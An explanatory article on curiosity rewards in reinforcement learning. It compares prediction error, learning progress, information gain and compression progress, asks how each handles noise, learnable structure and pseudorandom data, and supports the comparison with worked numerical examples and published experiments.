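# Curiosity Rewards in Reinforcement Learning and Whether They Favour Informative Data

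## Intrinsic rewards and the kinds of data an agent can meet

A curiosity reward is a number that a learning program computes from its own experience and tries to maximise. Engineers add these rewards to programs that learn by trial and error, mostly to make them explore when the task gives little feedback. The idea goes back to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. The reward is meant to steer the program towards experience it can learn from. Whether it succeeds depends on how the reward responds to the kinds of data the program will meet, which include random noise, trivia and information that is useful for new problems.

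### Task reward and intrinsic reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent starts in some state, picks an action, and receives from its environment a new state and a reward, which is a single number. It repeats this loop, often for millions of steps. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Often the agent's observation is only part of the state, such as the picture on a screen.

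Training of this kind works well when nearly every action earns some feedback, but badly when rewards are sparse. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) gives the usual example, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player moves between rooms and scores only by picking up an object or reaching an exit. According to *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), an agent that presses buttons at random collects the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. Until it finds a reward, it has nothing to learn from. A designer could add rewards by hand, say for getting closer to the exit, but Aubret and colleagues point out that measuring closeness correctly requires finding the shortest path, which is itself the navigation problem.

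The alternative is to let the agent generate part of its own reward:

r = r_task + β · r_intrinsic

Here r_task comes from the environment, r_intrinsic is calculated inside the agent, and β sets the weight of the intrinsic reward relative to the task reward. Setting β to zero gives ordinary reinforcement learning, and removing r_task gives pure exploration. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) explain in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* that the two terms also behave differently over time. A task reward is a fixed function of what happens in the environment, while an intrinsic reward depends on what the agent has already experienced, so the same room can give a large intrinsic reward on the first visit and almost none on the hundredth.

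### World models, bits and two kinds of uncertainty

Many intrinsic rewards rely on a world model, the part of the agent that predicts the next observation from past observations and actions. Some world models output a single guess, which is scored by its distance from the actual observation. Others output a probability for every possible observation. The standard score for these is the log-loss, −log₂ P(x), where P(x) is the probability the model gave to the actual observation x. An observation given probability 1/2 has a log-loss of 1 bit, one given 1/8 has a log-loss of 3 bits, and one given 0.99 has a log-loss of about 0.014 bits.

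These bits correspond to actual file size. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, using arithmetic coding. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next symbols in proportion to the model's probabilities. It keeps the piece for the symbol that occurred, then repeats the process within that piece for the next symbol. In their example, the text is "AIXI". The model gives the first A a probability of 0.45, which leaves the interval from 0 to 0.45. It gives I a probability of 0.6 after A, which leaves the interval from 0.09 to 0.36. By the end, the width of the interval equals the probability of the whole text, and identifying an interval of width w takes about −log₂ w binary digits. A receiver with the same model can reverse the steps and recover the text exactly. The total log-loss therefore equals the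 length of the compressed file to within a couple of bits, so a model that predicts better produces a shorter file.

Learning can reduce the number of bits a model uses to encode data only down to a limit. Suppose a bent coin lands heads nine times in ten. A model that assigns even odds uses 1 bit per toss. A model that has learned the bias uses 0.47 bits on average, and by Shannon's source coding theorem no model can use fewer. Learning can therefore remove at most 0.53 bits per toss, and none if the coin is fair.

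The literature calls the removable part of uncertainty epistemic and the rest aleatoric. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might give even odds in both cases, but could remove only the uncertainty about the word, by looking it up in a dictionary.

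Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that "removable" is an imprecise term. Much depends on which data the learner can get. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a small world with two regions. In the first, every label is a fresh coin toss. In the second, every label equals one hidden bit, fixed in advance. A learner that samples only the first region never learns anything about the second, while a single observation in the second region reveals the hidden bit. So when an agent chooses where to go, what it can learn depends partly on its own policy.

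The learner's limits also blur the line between reducible and irreducible error. A model too small to represent a pattern keeps making errors that a larger one would avoid. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes one school that counts such errors as irreducible and another that does not. In the strict sense, irreducible noise is randomness that no amount of data or learning makes predictable.

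### Prediction error as a reward

The simplest curiosity reward is the world model's error itself. The agent predicts the next observation, acts, compares, and collects a reward equal to the size of the mistake:

r_intrinsic = ‖predicted next observation − actual next observation‖

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) traces this formula to the first of Schmidhuber's 1991 proposals. The reasoning is that a model errs less on the kinds of data it has trained on, so a large error indicates unfamiliar data. As the model improves on that data, the reward shrinks and the agent has a reason to explore elsewhere.

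Raw pixels make a poor thing to predict. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, imagine an agent watching leaves in a breeze. No model will place every leaf correctly, so the error stays high, though the leaves have no bearing on anything the agent does. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) predicts a summary of the observation instead:

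1. An encoder turns each observation into a list of 288 numbers, its features.
2. An inverse model takes the features of two successive observations and guesses which action the agent took in between. Training the encoder on this guess favours features that reveal the agent's own actions. Leaves do not help, so the encoder has no reason to keep them.
3. A forward model takes the current features and the action and predicts the next features. The squared error of that prediction, times a constant, is the reward.

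Pathak and colleagues tested this in VizDoom, a 3D game, on a nine-room map where the only task reward was +1 for reaching a vest. From a start 270 steps away by the best route, the same learning algorithm always reached the vest with ICM and never without curiosity. From 350 steps away, ICM succeeded in 66% of runs. They also replaced 40% of the image with white noise that the agent could not influence. ICM still got a perfect score from the nearer start, while a version that predicted pixels did much worse.

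Random Network Distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues introduced a year later, computes a reward without predicting the future. It uses two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it converts each observation into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. The predictor network is trained on the observations the agent has met to reproduce the target's output. The reward is the predictor's squared error on the latest observation. This error is small on familiar screens because the predictor has already trained on similar ones. In a test on handwritten digits, the predictor's error on a class of digit fell as the number of training examples from that class increased.

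RND's design follows from four reasons a prediction can be wrong. The model may have seen too few similar examples, the target may be random, the model may lack the necessary information or capacity, or training may fail to find the best fit. Only the shortage of examples is a sign of novelty. RND's target is a fixed function of its input, so randomness in what happens next does not make it harder to predict, and a predictor with the same architecture as the target has enough capacity to match it.

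On Montezuma's Revenge the RND agent averaged 8,152 points, against 4,753 for an average human and 2,497 for the same algorithm with no bonus. That was a record for methods without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state, though the bonus may account for only part of the result. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) tested several bonuses on the same agent and found that an older one, which estimates how often the agent has seen similar screens, matched the newer ones. It used RND's bonus without the other techniques from the original RND paper.

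### The noisy TV

Burda and colleagues also ran an agent with a forward-prediction bonus, otherwise built like the RND agent. It averaged 400 points on Montezuma's Revenge, far below the agent with no bonus. The game ran with "sticky actions", a setting that sometimes repeats the agent's previous action in place of the one it chose, so near a doorway the agent could not know whether one more step would take it through. By the end of training, it was going back and forth between two rooms, where the prediction error never went away.

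The noisy-TV problem is the tendency of an agent rewarded for surprise to stay in front of a source of irreducible noise. Suppose each press of a button switches a television to one of eight equally likely channels. A perfect model gives each channel a probability of 1/8, so its log-loss stays at 3 bits per press, however many times the agent presses the button. In a corridor that the model has learned, the loss is close to zero. An agent that maximises prediction error will therefore stay and press the button.

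The main evidence on how much this matters in practice comes from *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents with forward-prediction error as their only reward in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two simulated-robot tasks and two mazes. They also withheld the signal that a game had ended, because staying alive raises the score in many games and the signal would have leaked the goal.

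Agents using ICM-style features scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, compared with 70% for agents using features from a fixed random network. In some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than random play. In Mario, a run with 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels.

The study attributes the good results to game designers laying out their levels so that new sights and progress go together. Sometimes the link was more accidental. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards*, a companion article, describes a Bowling agent that outplayed agents trained on the score, probably because the scoreboard flashes unpredictably after a strike.

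None of the games showed the noisy-TV problem, so Burda and colleagues created it in a nine-room maze with a single reward at the far end. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it, while agents with a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the reward consistently in long runs. ICM's features gave little protection, probably because they retain the consequences of the agent's own actions, and changing the channel is one of those consequences. They add that prediction errors can also persist in a world that isn't random, if the model is too weak or the agent can't observe the relevant facts.

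Later proposals change what the agent is rewarded for. Some reward learning progress, which is the reduction in the model's error, and others reward information gain, which is how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. Newer methods such as those in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) and *Curiosity-Critic* train a second model to predict the size of the world model's errors.

### Five kinds of data

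To compare such rewards, we need to know which data they should favour. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) offers a starting point by separating structure in data from randomness. The method considers only programs that run within a time limit, and selects the one that minimises the program's own length plus the bits still needed to specify the data given the program. The program's length measures structure, and the remaining bits measure randomness. Repetitive code and plain colour gradients have little of either. Photographs of animals have a lot of structure, but shuffling their pixels leaves almost none and creates a great deal of randomness.

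Structure in this sense need not be useful. Finzi and colleagues stress that their measure does not depend on whether what a model learns will matter for a given task. Learning how keys and doors work in one room helps an agent in every later room. An agent can also memorise a page of random digits painted on one wall if it returns to that wall, but this knowledge predicts nothing else. The distinction between these two kinds of learnable data depends on which future situations are considered, and an agent with no task needs some other basis for choosing them.

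Pseudorandom data is orderly but looks random. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a much longer string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from true randomness with more than a negligible advantage. (A test is polynomial-time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.) Cryptographers conjecture that such generators exist, and software relies on them daily. The JAX programming library, for example, makes random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. The output looks like noise to an agent with limited computing power and no seed, though an observer with unlimited time could find its short description by trying every seed.

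An ideal selective reward, one that pays only for learning of lasting use, would treat the five kinds as follows.

| Kind of data | Example | Error of the world model with practice | Ideal payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | A corridor after a thousand visits | Already at its floor | Nothing |
| Learnable and reusable | How keys open doors | Falls here and in new places | In proportion to the improvement in new places |
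| Learnable but useless | Fixed random digits on one wall | Falls here only | Nothing |
| Irreducibly random | Television static | Stays at the entropy of the source | Nothing |
| Pseudorandom | An encrypted stream without its key | Stays where true randomness would leave it | Nothing while the seed is out of reach |

The labels depend on both the data and the agent, and they change over time. A door mechanism moves from learnable to known as the agent masters it. An encrypted stream becomes predictable once the agent has the key, and the reward for observing it should then depend on whether its contents help the agent predict anything else.

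## Rewards for falling prediction error and for information gain

An agent rewarded for prediction error can keep earning reward by watching television static, because its error never falls. An obvious fix is to reward the decrease in error instead of its size. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) described an agent that learned to estimate how reliable its predictions were and was rewarded according to the expected rate of change in that reliability. In a small artificial environment with random outcomes, this agent could build a better world model than earlier systems, which gathered training data by methods such as random search. Schmidhuber later compared such agents to babies and scientists, who lose interest both in what they can already predict and in what stays unpredictable despite some effort.

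The reward is learning progress:

r_intrinsic = error before learning − error after learning

An agent rewarded for falling prediction error has to choose which data to measure the earlier and later errors on, and a poor choice can cancel the benefit of using this reward.

### Three sources

Take a very simple learner. For each source of data it keeps one number as its prediction, and after every observation it moves that number a fifth of the way towards the observed value. It watches three sources, five times each:

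- A familiar corridor gives an error of 0.05 every time, from jitter in the camera.
- A door mechanism that always behaves the same way gives an error of 1.0 at first. Each update cuts it by 20%, to 0.8, 0.64, 0.51, 0.41 and finally 0.33.
- Television static gives an error that averages 1.0 and never improves.

| Source | Total paid for error | Total paid for the true fall in error | Total paid for the fall on the observation just trained on |
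|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Door | 3.36 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Static | 5.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The static gets more reward than the door when the reward is prediction error, but less when it is the true fall in error. The last column instead measures the fall on the observation that caused the update. Each update moves the prediction a fifth of the way towards that observation, so the error on it drops by 20% even if it was pure noise. By this measure the static again gets more reward than the door, although the next frame of static is as hard to predict as before.

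### Estimating the fall

Comparing the latest error with the one before it is no better. When an agent walks from the static to the corridor, its error drops from 1.0 to 0.05, so it would receive a reward of 0.95 without having learned anything. The two errors have to come from the same kind of data.

One solution is to score the same observation with two versions of the model. Achiam and Sastry (2017), in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use

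r_intrinsic = log P_new(s′ | s, a) − log P_old(s′ | s, a)

where s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. P_new is the current model and P_old is the model from k updates earlier. Their algorithm scores each new batch of experience before training on it, so neither model has had the chance to fit those particular observations. This avoids the fault in the table's last column.

Another solution is to divide experience into regions and follow the error in each. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner did this in 2007 with an algorithm called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, which works as follows:

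1. The robot stores each experience as a set of sensor readings, a motor command and an outcome. At first all experiences belong to one region.
2. When a region holds too many experiences, the algorithm splits it in two. It picks the cut that makes the outcomes within each half as similar as possible.
3. Each region has its own predictor and its own record of errors. Progress is the average error in an earlier window of time minus the average error in the latest window.
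4. The robot considers several possible actions, finds the region each one falls in, and usually takes the action whose region shows the most progress. Occasionally it acts at random.

They tried it on a Sony AIBO robot dog, which lay on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and a swinging toy it could swat. The robot's behaviour developed in an order that nobody had programmed. Its movements had no pattern at first, and then it went through phases in which one kind of movement dominated. It began to bite the first toy and swat the second only after these phases.

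Following the slope of the error works only if the agent can measure it, and noise makes that hard. Suppose readings of the static's error scatter around 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The agent takes one reading before the first update and one after each of the five, then fits a straight line through the six. For the door, the line falls by 0.13 per update. For the static, the true slope is zero, but the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.12. If the readings follow a bell curve, the static will seem to improve faster than the door about 13% of the time. With ten independent channels of static, at least one will seem to improve faster than the door about 76% of the time, and an agent that goes wherever progress looks greatest will then choose static over the door.

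Averaging a hundred readings at each point would cut the scatter tenfold, but it would take 600 observations, when 20 are enough to reduce the door's error to about 0.01. Methods that train a second model to predict the error depend less on individual readings.

A reward that takes less computation is based on how far an update moves the model's weights, without measuring errors. In the three-source example, the model's only weight is its single number, which moves by a fifth of the error. The rewards are therefore those in the table's last column, where the static gets a larger reward than the door. Rewarding weight change makes sense only if the learner stops adjusting to noise.

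### Information gain

To compute information gain, the agent gives a probability to each candidate model θ of its environment and revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation. The reward is the KL divergence between the two sets of beliefs:

information gain = Σ p(θ | after) · log₂ [ p(θ | after) / p(θ | before) ]

where the sum runs over all candidate models. It is zero if the probabilities stay put and positive if any of them move. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, trace its use as a reward to a 1995 paper by Jan Storck, Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber. Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi, who studied human attention, called the same quantity Bayesian surprise.

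Static yields a little information gain at first, because the agent can learn its average brightness. Suppose the agent knows how widely the brightness varies but initially knows nothing about the average. After n frames, the next one provides an average information gain of ½ log₂(1 + 1/n) bits. This is 0.5 bits after one frame and 0.007 bits after a hundred, even though the frames remain just as random.

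Aubret and colleagues explain why learning progress and information gain often agree. If the agent knew the true model of its environment, it could calculate how much switching to that model would reduce its log-loss. This reduction is the average of log P_true(s′) − log P_model(s′). Because the agent doesn't know the true model, it substitutes its own model after more training, which gives learning progress. The substitution gets better with more data, provided that one of the candidate models is correct and training finds it.

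On a single observation, however, information gain can be positive even though the agent's predictions get worse. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a coin lands heads nine times in ten, and gives the other 10% to the coin being fair. The coin is in fact biased, but the next toss is tails. Bayes' rule raises the probability of a fair coin from 10% to 36%, which is an information gain of 0.34 bits. Scoring the same toss again shows progress of 0.79 bits, because the agent now gives tails a higher probability. But the update has moved the agent's beliefs away from the truth, so its expected log-loss on future tosses has risen from 0.48 to 0.57 bits.

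A Bayesian agent with a sound prior can expect its predictions to improve on average, even though chance observations sometimes make them worse. Information gain still rewards these misleading observations, while learning progress measured on fresh data would penalise them. The two rewards also differ when the world keeps changing. An agent that follows a drifting target may have to learn continually just to keep its error constant. Learning progress then gives no reward, while information gain rewards the change in the agent's beliefs at every step.

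### Approximating the beliefs

Exact Bayesian updating is infeasible for a neural network because it requires summing over every possible setting of the weights. VIME approximates it with a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight has a mean and a standard deviation instead of a single value. For every new transition, VIME calculates how far one training step on that transition would shift these means and standard deviations. It measures the shift by the KL divergence between the old and new weight distributions, which has a simple formula because VIME treats the weights as independent and normally distributed. VIME divides this divergence by a typical recent value and adds it to the task reward. Houthooft and colleagues also show that compression progress, the number of bits an improved model saves on old data, is nearly the same quantity.

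VIME was tested on simulated control tasks with a reward only at the goal: driving a car out of a valley, swinging up a pole, and making a two-legged "cheetah" run five units forward. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions almost never reached the goal, and agents with a prediction-error reward also did poorly. VIME reached the goal in most cases. On a harder task, in which a two-link swimmer must collect apples and avoid bombs, VIME learned to move coherently before receiving any task reward.

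The quality of the approximation affects how well the agent explores. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) kept VIME's reward and policy-learning algorithm but replaced the independent bell curves with a richer description of the weights, and exploration improved considerably on all three tasks tested.

An ensemble is simpler. The agent trains several world models separately and measures how much they disagree about what will happen next:

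expected information gain ≈ entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

The entropy of a prediction is its expected log-loss if its probabilities are correct. Suppose two models predict a yes-or-no event. If both assign "yes" a probability of 50%, the average prediction and each model's prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so the reward is zero. If one model assigns 90% and the other 10%, the average is still 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each model's prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. Subtracting this leaves a reward of 0.53 bits. An agent that looked only at the average prediction could not distinguish the two cases, although more data would help only in the second.

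Ensembles also let the agent calculate disagreement before it acts, whereas it can calculate the information gain of an observation only after making it. The drawback, as Aubret and colleagues note, is the computation needed to train several models.

### What the theory guarantees

For years these rewards had little formal backing. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the information-gain reward fades to zero as data accumulates, even in a noisy environment, a guarantee that the prediction-error reward lacks. The agent's estimates of long-term reward then converge to those of the original task, so the bonus does not permanently distort its behaviour.

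The proof assumes that the next state is a fixed function of the current state and action plus bell-curve noise, and that the agent's prior gives some weight to the truth. If no candidate model fits the environment, the theorem does not apply. The reward can also fade very slowly. For one standard kind of model, it shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where n is the number of observations, d is the number of inputs and α measures how smooth the true function is. If α = 1, cutting the reward tenfold takes 10,000 times as much data with two inputs and a trillion times as much with ten. Caron and colleagues note that this rate describes passive sampling and that an agent that chooses its data may do better.

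Their experiments fit the theory. They used a version of the car-in-a-valley task in which noise was greater at higher speeds and near the valley floor. While an agent acted at random, its ensemble's disagreement fell towards zero, but its prediction error and the entropy of its predictions levelled off well above zero. They then gave agents 1,000 steps to solve the task by planning inside their learned models. Agents that sought disagreement succeeded in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 8 of 20 for agents that sought high entropy.

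Planning accounts for much of that success. With constant noise, a planning agent that sought disagreement solved the task in 17 of 20 runs. An agent with the same reward that learned only from its past experience did no better than random behaviour in the same number of steps. In four simulated mazes, planning without the information reward helped little, so the gain came from using the two together.

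### When plain surprise does as well

Achiam and Sastry compared their learning-progress reward with surprisal, the log-loss of the current model, −log P(s′ | s, a). Surprisal is a form of prediction error, so in principle it should suffer from the noisy-TV problem, but it gave the most consistent results of the rewards they proposed.

With k = 1, learning progress did well on the pole and cheetah tasks. It failed on the car task because the world model learned the simple physics so quickly that the reward dropped to zero before the agent found the goal. It did not produce enough exploration on a swimming task. Comparing models ten updates apart made results on these control tasks much worse, for reasons that were unclear.

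The results were closer on Atari games. In Freeway, where the player must cross a long road before scoring, 6 of 10 runs found the reward with no bonus, 8 with learning progress and all 10 with surprisal. In BankHeist, agents reached high scores almost 20% sooner with learning progress than with no bonus, and 10% sooner with surprisal. Surprisal added about a third as much computation per iteration as VIME, and it reached about the same median score on the swimmer task with apples and bombs.

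These results provide little evidence about resistance to noise. The simulated control tasks were deterministic, and the only randomness in the Atari games was how many frames each action lasted. Achiam and Sastry argue that surprisal is safe as long as the agent finds the task reward before its world model has learned everything except the noise. That is a reasonable assumption when there is a task reward to find, but it doesn't apply to an agent driven by curiosity alone. The VIME results have the same limitation, and the car task is an especially weak test of curiosity, since an agent could solve it with a bonus from a random network that never learned anything.

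### Which learners make these rewards work

Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019), in *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, tested the rewards on a problem where noise was the main difficulty. At each step, their agent picked one of several number sources, saw one value, and updated its estimate of that source's average. It had no surroundings to move through, and its only goal was to keep all the estimates accurate. They compared 14 rewards under about 50,000 combinations of settings, running each 200 times.

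The basic problem had four sources. One was constant, two were noisy around a fixed average, and one drifted. A good agent would sample all four, drop the constant source quickly and the noisy ones after a while, and then spend most of its time on the drifting one.

With learners that always moved a fixed fraction of the way towards each new value, rewards for weight change and Bayesian surprise drew the agent to the noisy sources, as the three-source arithmetic predicts. Rewarding the slope of the error worked little better, and only one of twelve settings for the length and overlap of its two windows produced good behaviour. The version tested rewarded the absolute size of the slope, so chance differences added up instead of cancelling, which may explain part of the failure.

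Linke and colleagues then let each learner adjust its own step size, and called such learners "introspective". The method, Autostep, shrinks the step when successive errors keep changing sign, which suggests noise, and keeps it large when they keep the same sign. Rewarding weight change now led the agent to the drifting source and gave the lowest average error of any reward, 0.108. Squared prediction error gave 0.292. The slope of the error gave 0.124, but none of its window settings produced the right preferences, and the agent spread its choices almost evenly.

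Weight change does well here for a mathematical reason. For a Bayesian learner whose beliefs about an average form a bell curve of fixed width σ, information gain equals (change in weight)² / (2σ²). If a learner stops updating when new data is uninformative, its weight change can therefore serve as a substitute for information gain that takes little compute. Linke and colleagues conclude that effort should go into building better learners and pairing them with simple rewards.

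In a harder problem with eight sources, the reward for weight change again performed best. The learner rewarded by the study's approximation of Bayesian surprise ended up almost always choosing one source that jumped at irregular intervals, and did worse than picking sources at random. The approximation assumed normally distributed data with a slowly changing spread, and the jumps violated that assumption. Like VIME's independent weights, this result shows how much information gain depends on the quality of the beliefs used to calculate it.

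It is unclear how far the result carries over to large neural networks, because the sources were independent and the agent had nowhere to travel. The result also depends on how good behaviour is defined. The drifting source was a random walk, so what the agent learned about its position soon went out of date. Following it made sense because the goal was to be accurate at every moment. If the goal were knowledge that stays useful, weight change would reward the agent indefinitely for learning things it would soon have to replace.

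## Rewards for compression progress

Scoring the world model on new data stops an agent from earning reward for fitting noise. The alternative is to keep scoring it on old data but penalise the model's size, so that memorising noise earns no reward. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, based a theory of curiosity on this alternative and claimed that it explains science, art and humour as well as exploration by machines.

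### Schmidhuber's proposal

The agent he describes works as follows:

1. It stores its entire history of observations, actions and rewards. By Schmidhuber's estimate, half the capacity of a human brain could hold a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits per second, roughly the rate of a film at reasonable resolution.
2. A compressor, such as a predictive neural network, keeps searching for a shorter encoding of that history.
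3. Each time the compressor improves, the agent receives a reward equal to the number of bits saved. A reinforcement learning algorithm then favours actions that lead to more savings.

The reward is

r_intrinsic(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1))

where h(≤t+1) is the history up to time t+1, p(t) is the old compressor, p(t+1) is the improved one, and C is the number of bits a compressor needs to reproduce the history. Both compressors have to encode the same history. Otherwise the difference would mostly reflect the new data that arrived in between.

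An agent rewarded for short encodings would sit in a dark room, where every frame is black, and one rewarded for long encodings would watch white noise. Rewarding reductions in encoding length gives the agent no lasting reason to do either. In the dark room, the compressor saves some bits when it learns that nothing ever happens, then no more. With white noise, it never saves any. The lasting rewards come from data with regularities that the compressor can find but has not found yet. Schmidhuber calls data beautiful to an observer if the observer can encode it in few bits, and interesting while that number is falling.

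### Counting the bits

The ideal value of C would be the Kolmogorov complexity of the history, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The first million digits of π have low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program can compute them, even though they pass simple statistical tests for randomness. No general method can find the shortest program for arbitrary data, so a real compressor has to use the best description it can find in the time available. Schmidhuber also suggests adding the logarithm of the program's running time to its length, which makes saving one bit worth as much as halving the running time.

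Minimum description length (MDL) is a practical version of the same idea. It prefers the model that gives the shortest two-part code:

total bits = bits for the model + bits for the data given the model

If the bent coin described earlier lands heads in 900 of 1,000 flips, a compressor that assumes even odds needs 1,000 bits to encode them. One that has learned the bias needs only 469 bits for the flips, but it must also encode the bias. A thousand flips determine the bias only to within about 0.01, so encoding it much more precisely would waste bits. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, give the standard number of bits for encoding a model's d parameters, given n observations, as about (d/2) log₂ n. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) adds that this holds for independent observations that the model family can describe correctly.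 Here the formula gives 5 bits, for a total of 474. If the compressor learns the bias after the thousandth flip, the reward is therefore 526 bits.

This coin offers almost no further reward. Another 1,000 flips let the compressor refine its estimate of the bias, which saves about 0.7 bits on average, but stating the estimate more precisely takes up half a bit of that. The new flips still take about 469 bits to store, and no compressor could do much better.

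A fair coin almost never earns a reward. With 500 heads in 1,000 flips, stating the bias would take 5 bits and save none, so the compressor keeps its original assumption. A chance excess of heads or tails would save enough to make up for those 5 bits only if the coin landed heads at least 542 times or at most 458, which happens in fewer than 1% of runs. More elaborate models would not help. Blier and Ollivier use a counting argument to show that the chance of any program shortening a given random sequence by more than 21 bits is at most about one in a million.

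### Prequential coding

Two-part codes work badly for neural networks. Blier and Ollivier measured how many bits it takes to send the labels of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, to someone who already has the photographs. Sending the labels without a model takes 166,000 bits, while sending just the weights of a good network at 32 bits each takes more than 428 million. The weights can be encoded more compactly, but as Finzi and colleagues point out, the two-part method does not specify how, and a model that is short in one code can be very long in another.

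Prequential coding avoids sending the weights:

1. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained network and agree on a training procedure, including its random seed.
2. The sender encodes the first batch of labels using the untrained network's predictions.
3. Both sides train the network on that batch, and the sender uses the updated network to encode the next one.
4. They repeat this until the data runs out.

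The receiver ends up with the labels and the trained network. The total length is the sum of the network's log-losses on each batch, measured before the network trains on that batch. This is roughly the area under the training-loss curve, so researchers can estimate it from an ordinary training run. On CIFAR-10 the total was 45,300 bits, or 27% of the length without a model.

The method penalises models that learn slowly at first. One large network needed 5,000 examples before its running total code length fell below that of using no model, although it was predicting new labels better than chance after about 1,000. Switching between models during training reduces this penalty.

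Subtracting the final network's log-loss on the same data from the prequential total gives the extra bits used while the network was still learning. Blier and Ollivier interpreted this difference as the information that the weights contain about the data. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, proved a version of this claim for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. For these networks, the expected difference is an upper bound on the description length of the weights. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and the related CIFAR-100, the difference also correlated at 0.9 or higher with how much worse the networks did on new images than on training images.

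### How it differs from information gain and learning progress

According to *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026), the three rewards overlap, but information gain usually leaves out model size, and learning progress always does. The coin example shows how much this omission can matter. In the table, the learner starts by treating every bias as equally likely, except in the first two rows, where it starts by assuming a fair coin.

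| Reward, in bits | 900 heads in 1,000 | 500 heads in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Compression progress, one update at the end | 526 | 0 |
| Learning progress, measured on one fresh flip | 0.53 | 0 |
| Information gain about the bias | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Compression progress, updating after every flip and ignoring model size | 5.4 | 4.7 |

Information gain is almost as high for the fair coin as for the biased one, because learning that a coin is fair is also a discovery. Compression progress rewards only discoveries that shorten the record. Learning progress on fresh data also distinguishes the coins, but it requires that extra data and would give a network with a million weights the same reward as a model with one weight.

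The last row shows a complication in Schmidhuber's formula. If the compressor updates after every flip, each update re-encodes only the flips seen so far, and later flips are never encoded with the original, naive compressor. The rewards then add up to the prequential length minus the final model's log-loss, a difference of only about 5 bits for either coin. Including the model's size in the compressed length would cancel nearly all of that. The formula gives a large reward for a discovery only if much relevant data is already stored, as when Newton's law of gravity shortened the record of many earlier observations.

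Houthooft and colleagues showed that, with exact Bayesian updating, compression progress and information gain are both KL divergences between the beliefs before and after an update, taken in opposite directions. The two measures nearly agree when each update is small, but can differ greatly after a large one. Swapping them made no significant difference in the researchers' experiments.

### Implementations and what they leave out

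Schmidhuber presents several of his earlier systems as approximations of the theory, including the 1991 agent rewarded for learning progress. In a 1997 system, two programs proposed experiments and bet against each other on the results, and the loser gave reward to the winner. Each program therefore gained reward by finding regularities that the other had missed.

Schmidhuber's *On Learning to Think* (2015) describes a more literal method of compression. It estimates the model's size as the number of non-zero weights times a small constant, and converts prediction errors to bits by assuming they follow a bell curve. Training then adds and removes connections, keeping a change only if the total number of bits falls. This guards against finding patterns in noise, but it overestimates the size of any network whose weights a short program could generate. To save time, the model can retrain on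 only selected parts of the history.

In *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) tested a program that chose which task a network should train on next. One of the program's rewards was the increase in the number of bits held in the network's weights. MDL penalises these bits, so a network trained to minimise total description length becomes more complex only when this saves more bits on the data. Growth is therefore a sign that the network has found something general. The signal depends on that training. A simpler reward, the growth in the squared size of the weights, was unreliable on networks with no penalty for large weights. Across all the rewards they tested, using a reward to choose tasks sometimes halved the training time.

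Each of these shortcuts leaves out part of the original theory. Rewards based only on prediction ignore the bits needed to describe the model, and methods that replay samples don't use the full history. Statistical predictors also miss regularities like those in the digits of π, which only a search over programs would find. VIME's link to compression relies on the variational code, which Blier and Ollivier found needed 89,000 bits to encode the CIFAR-10 labels, about twice as many as prequential coding. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) proposes rewarding curious agents for improved prediction, with a separate penalty for computation.

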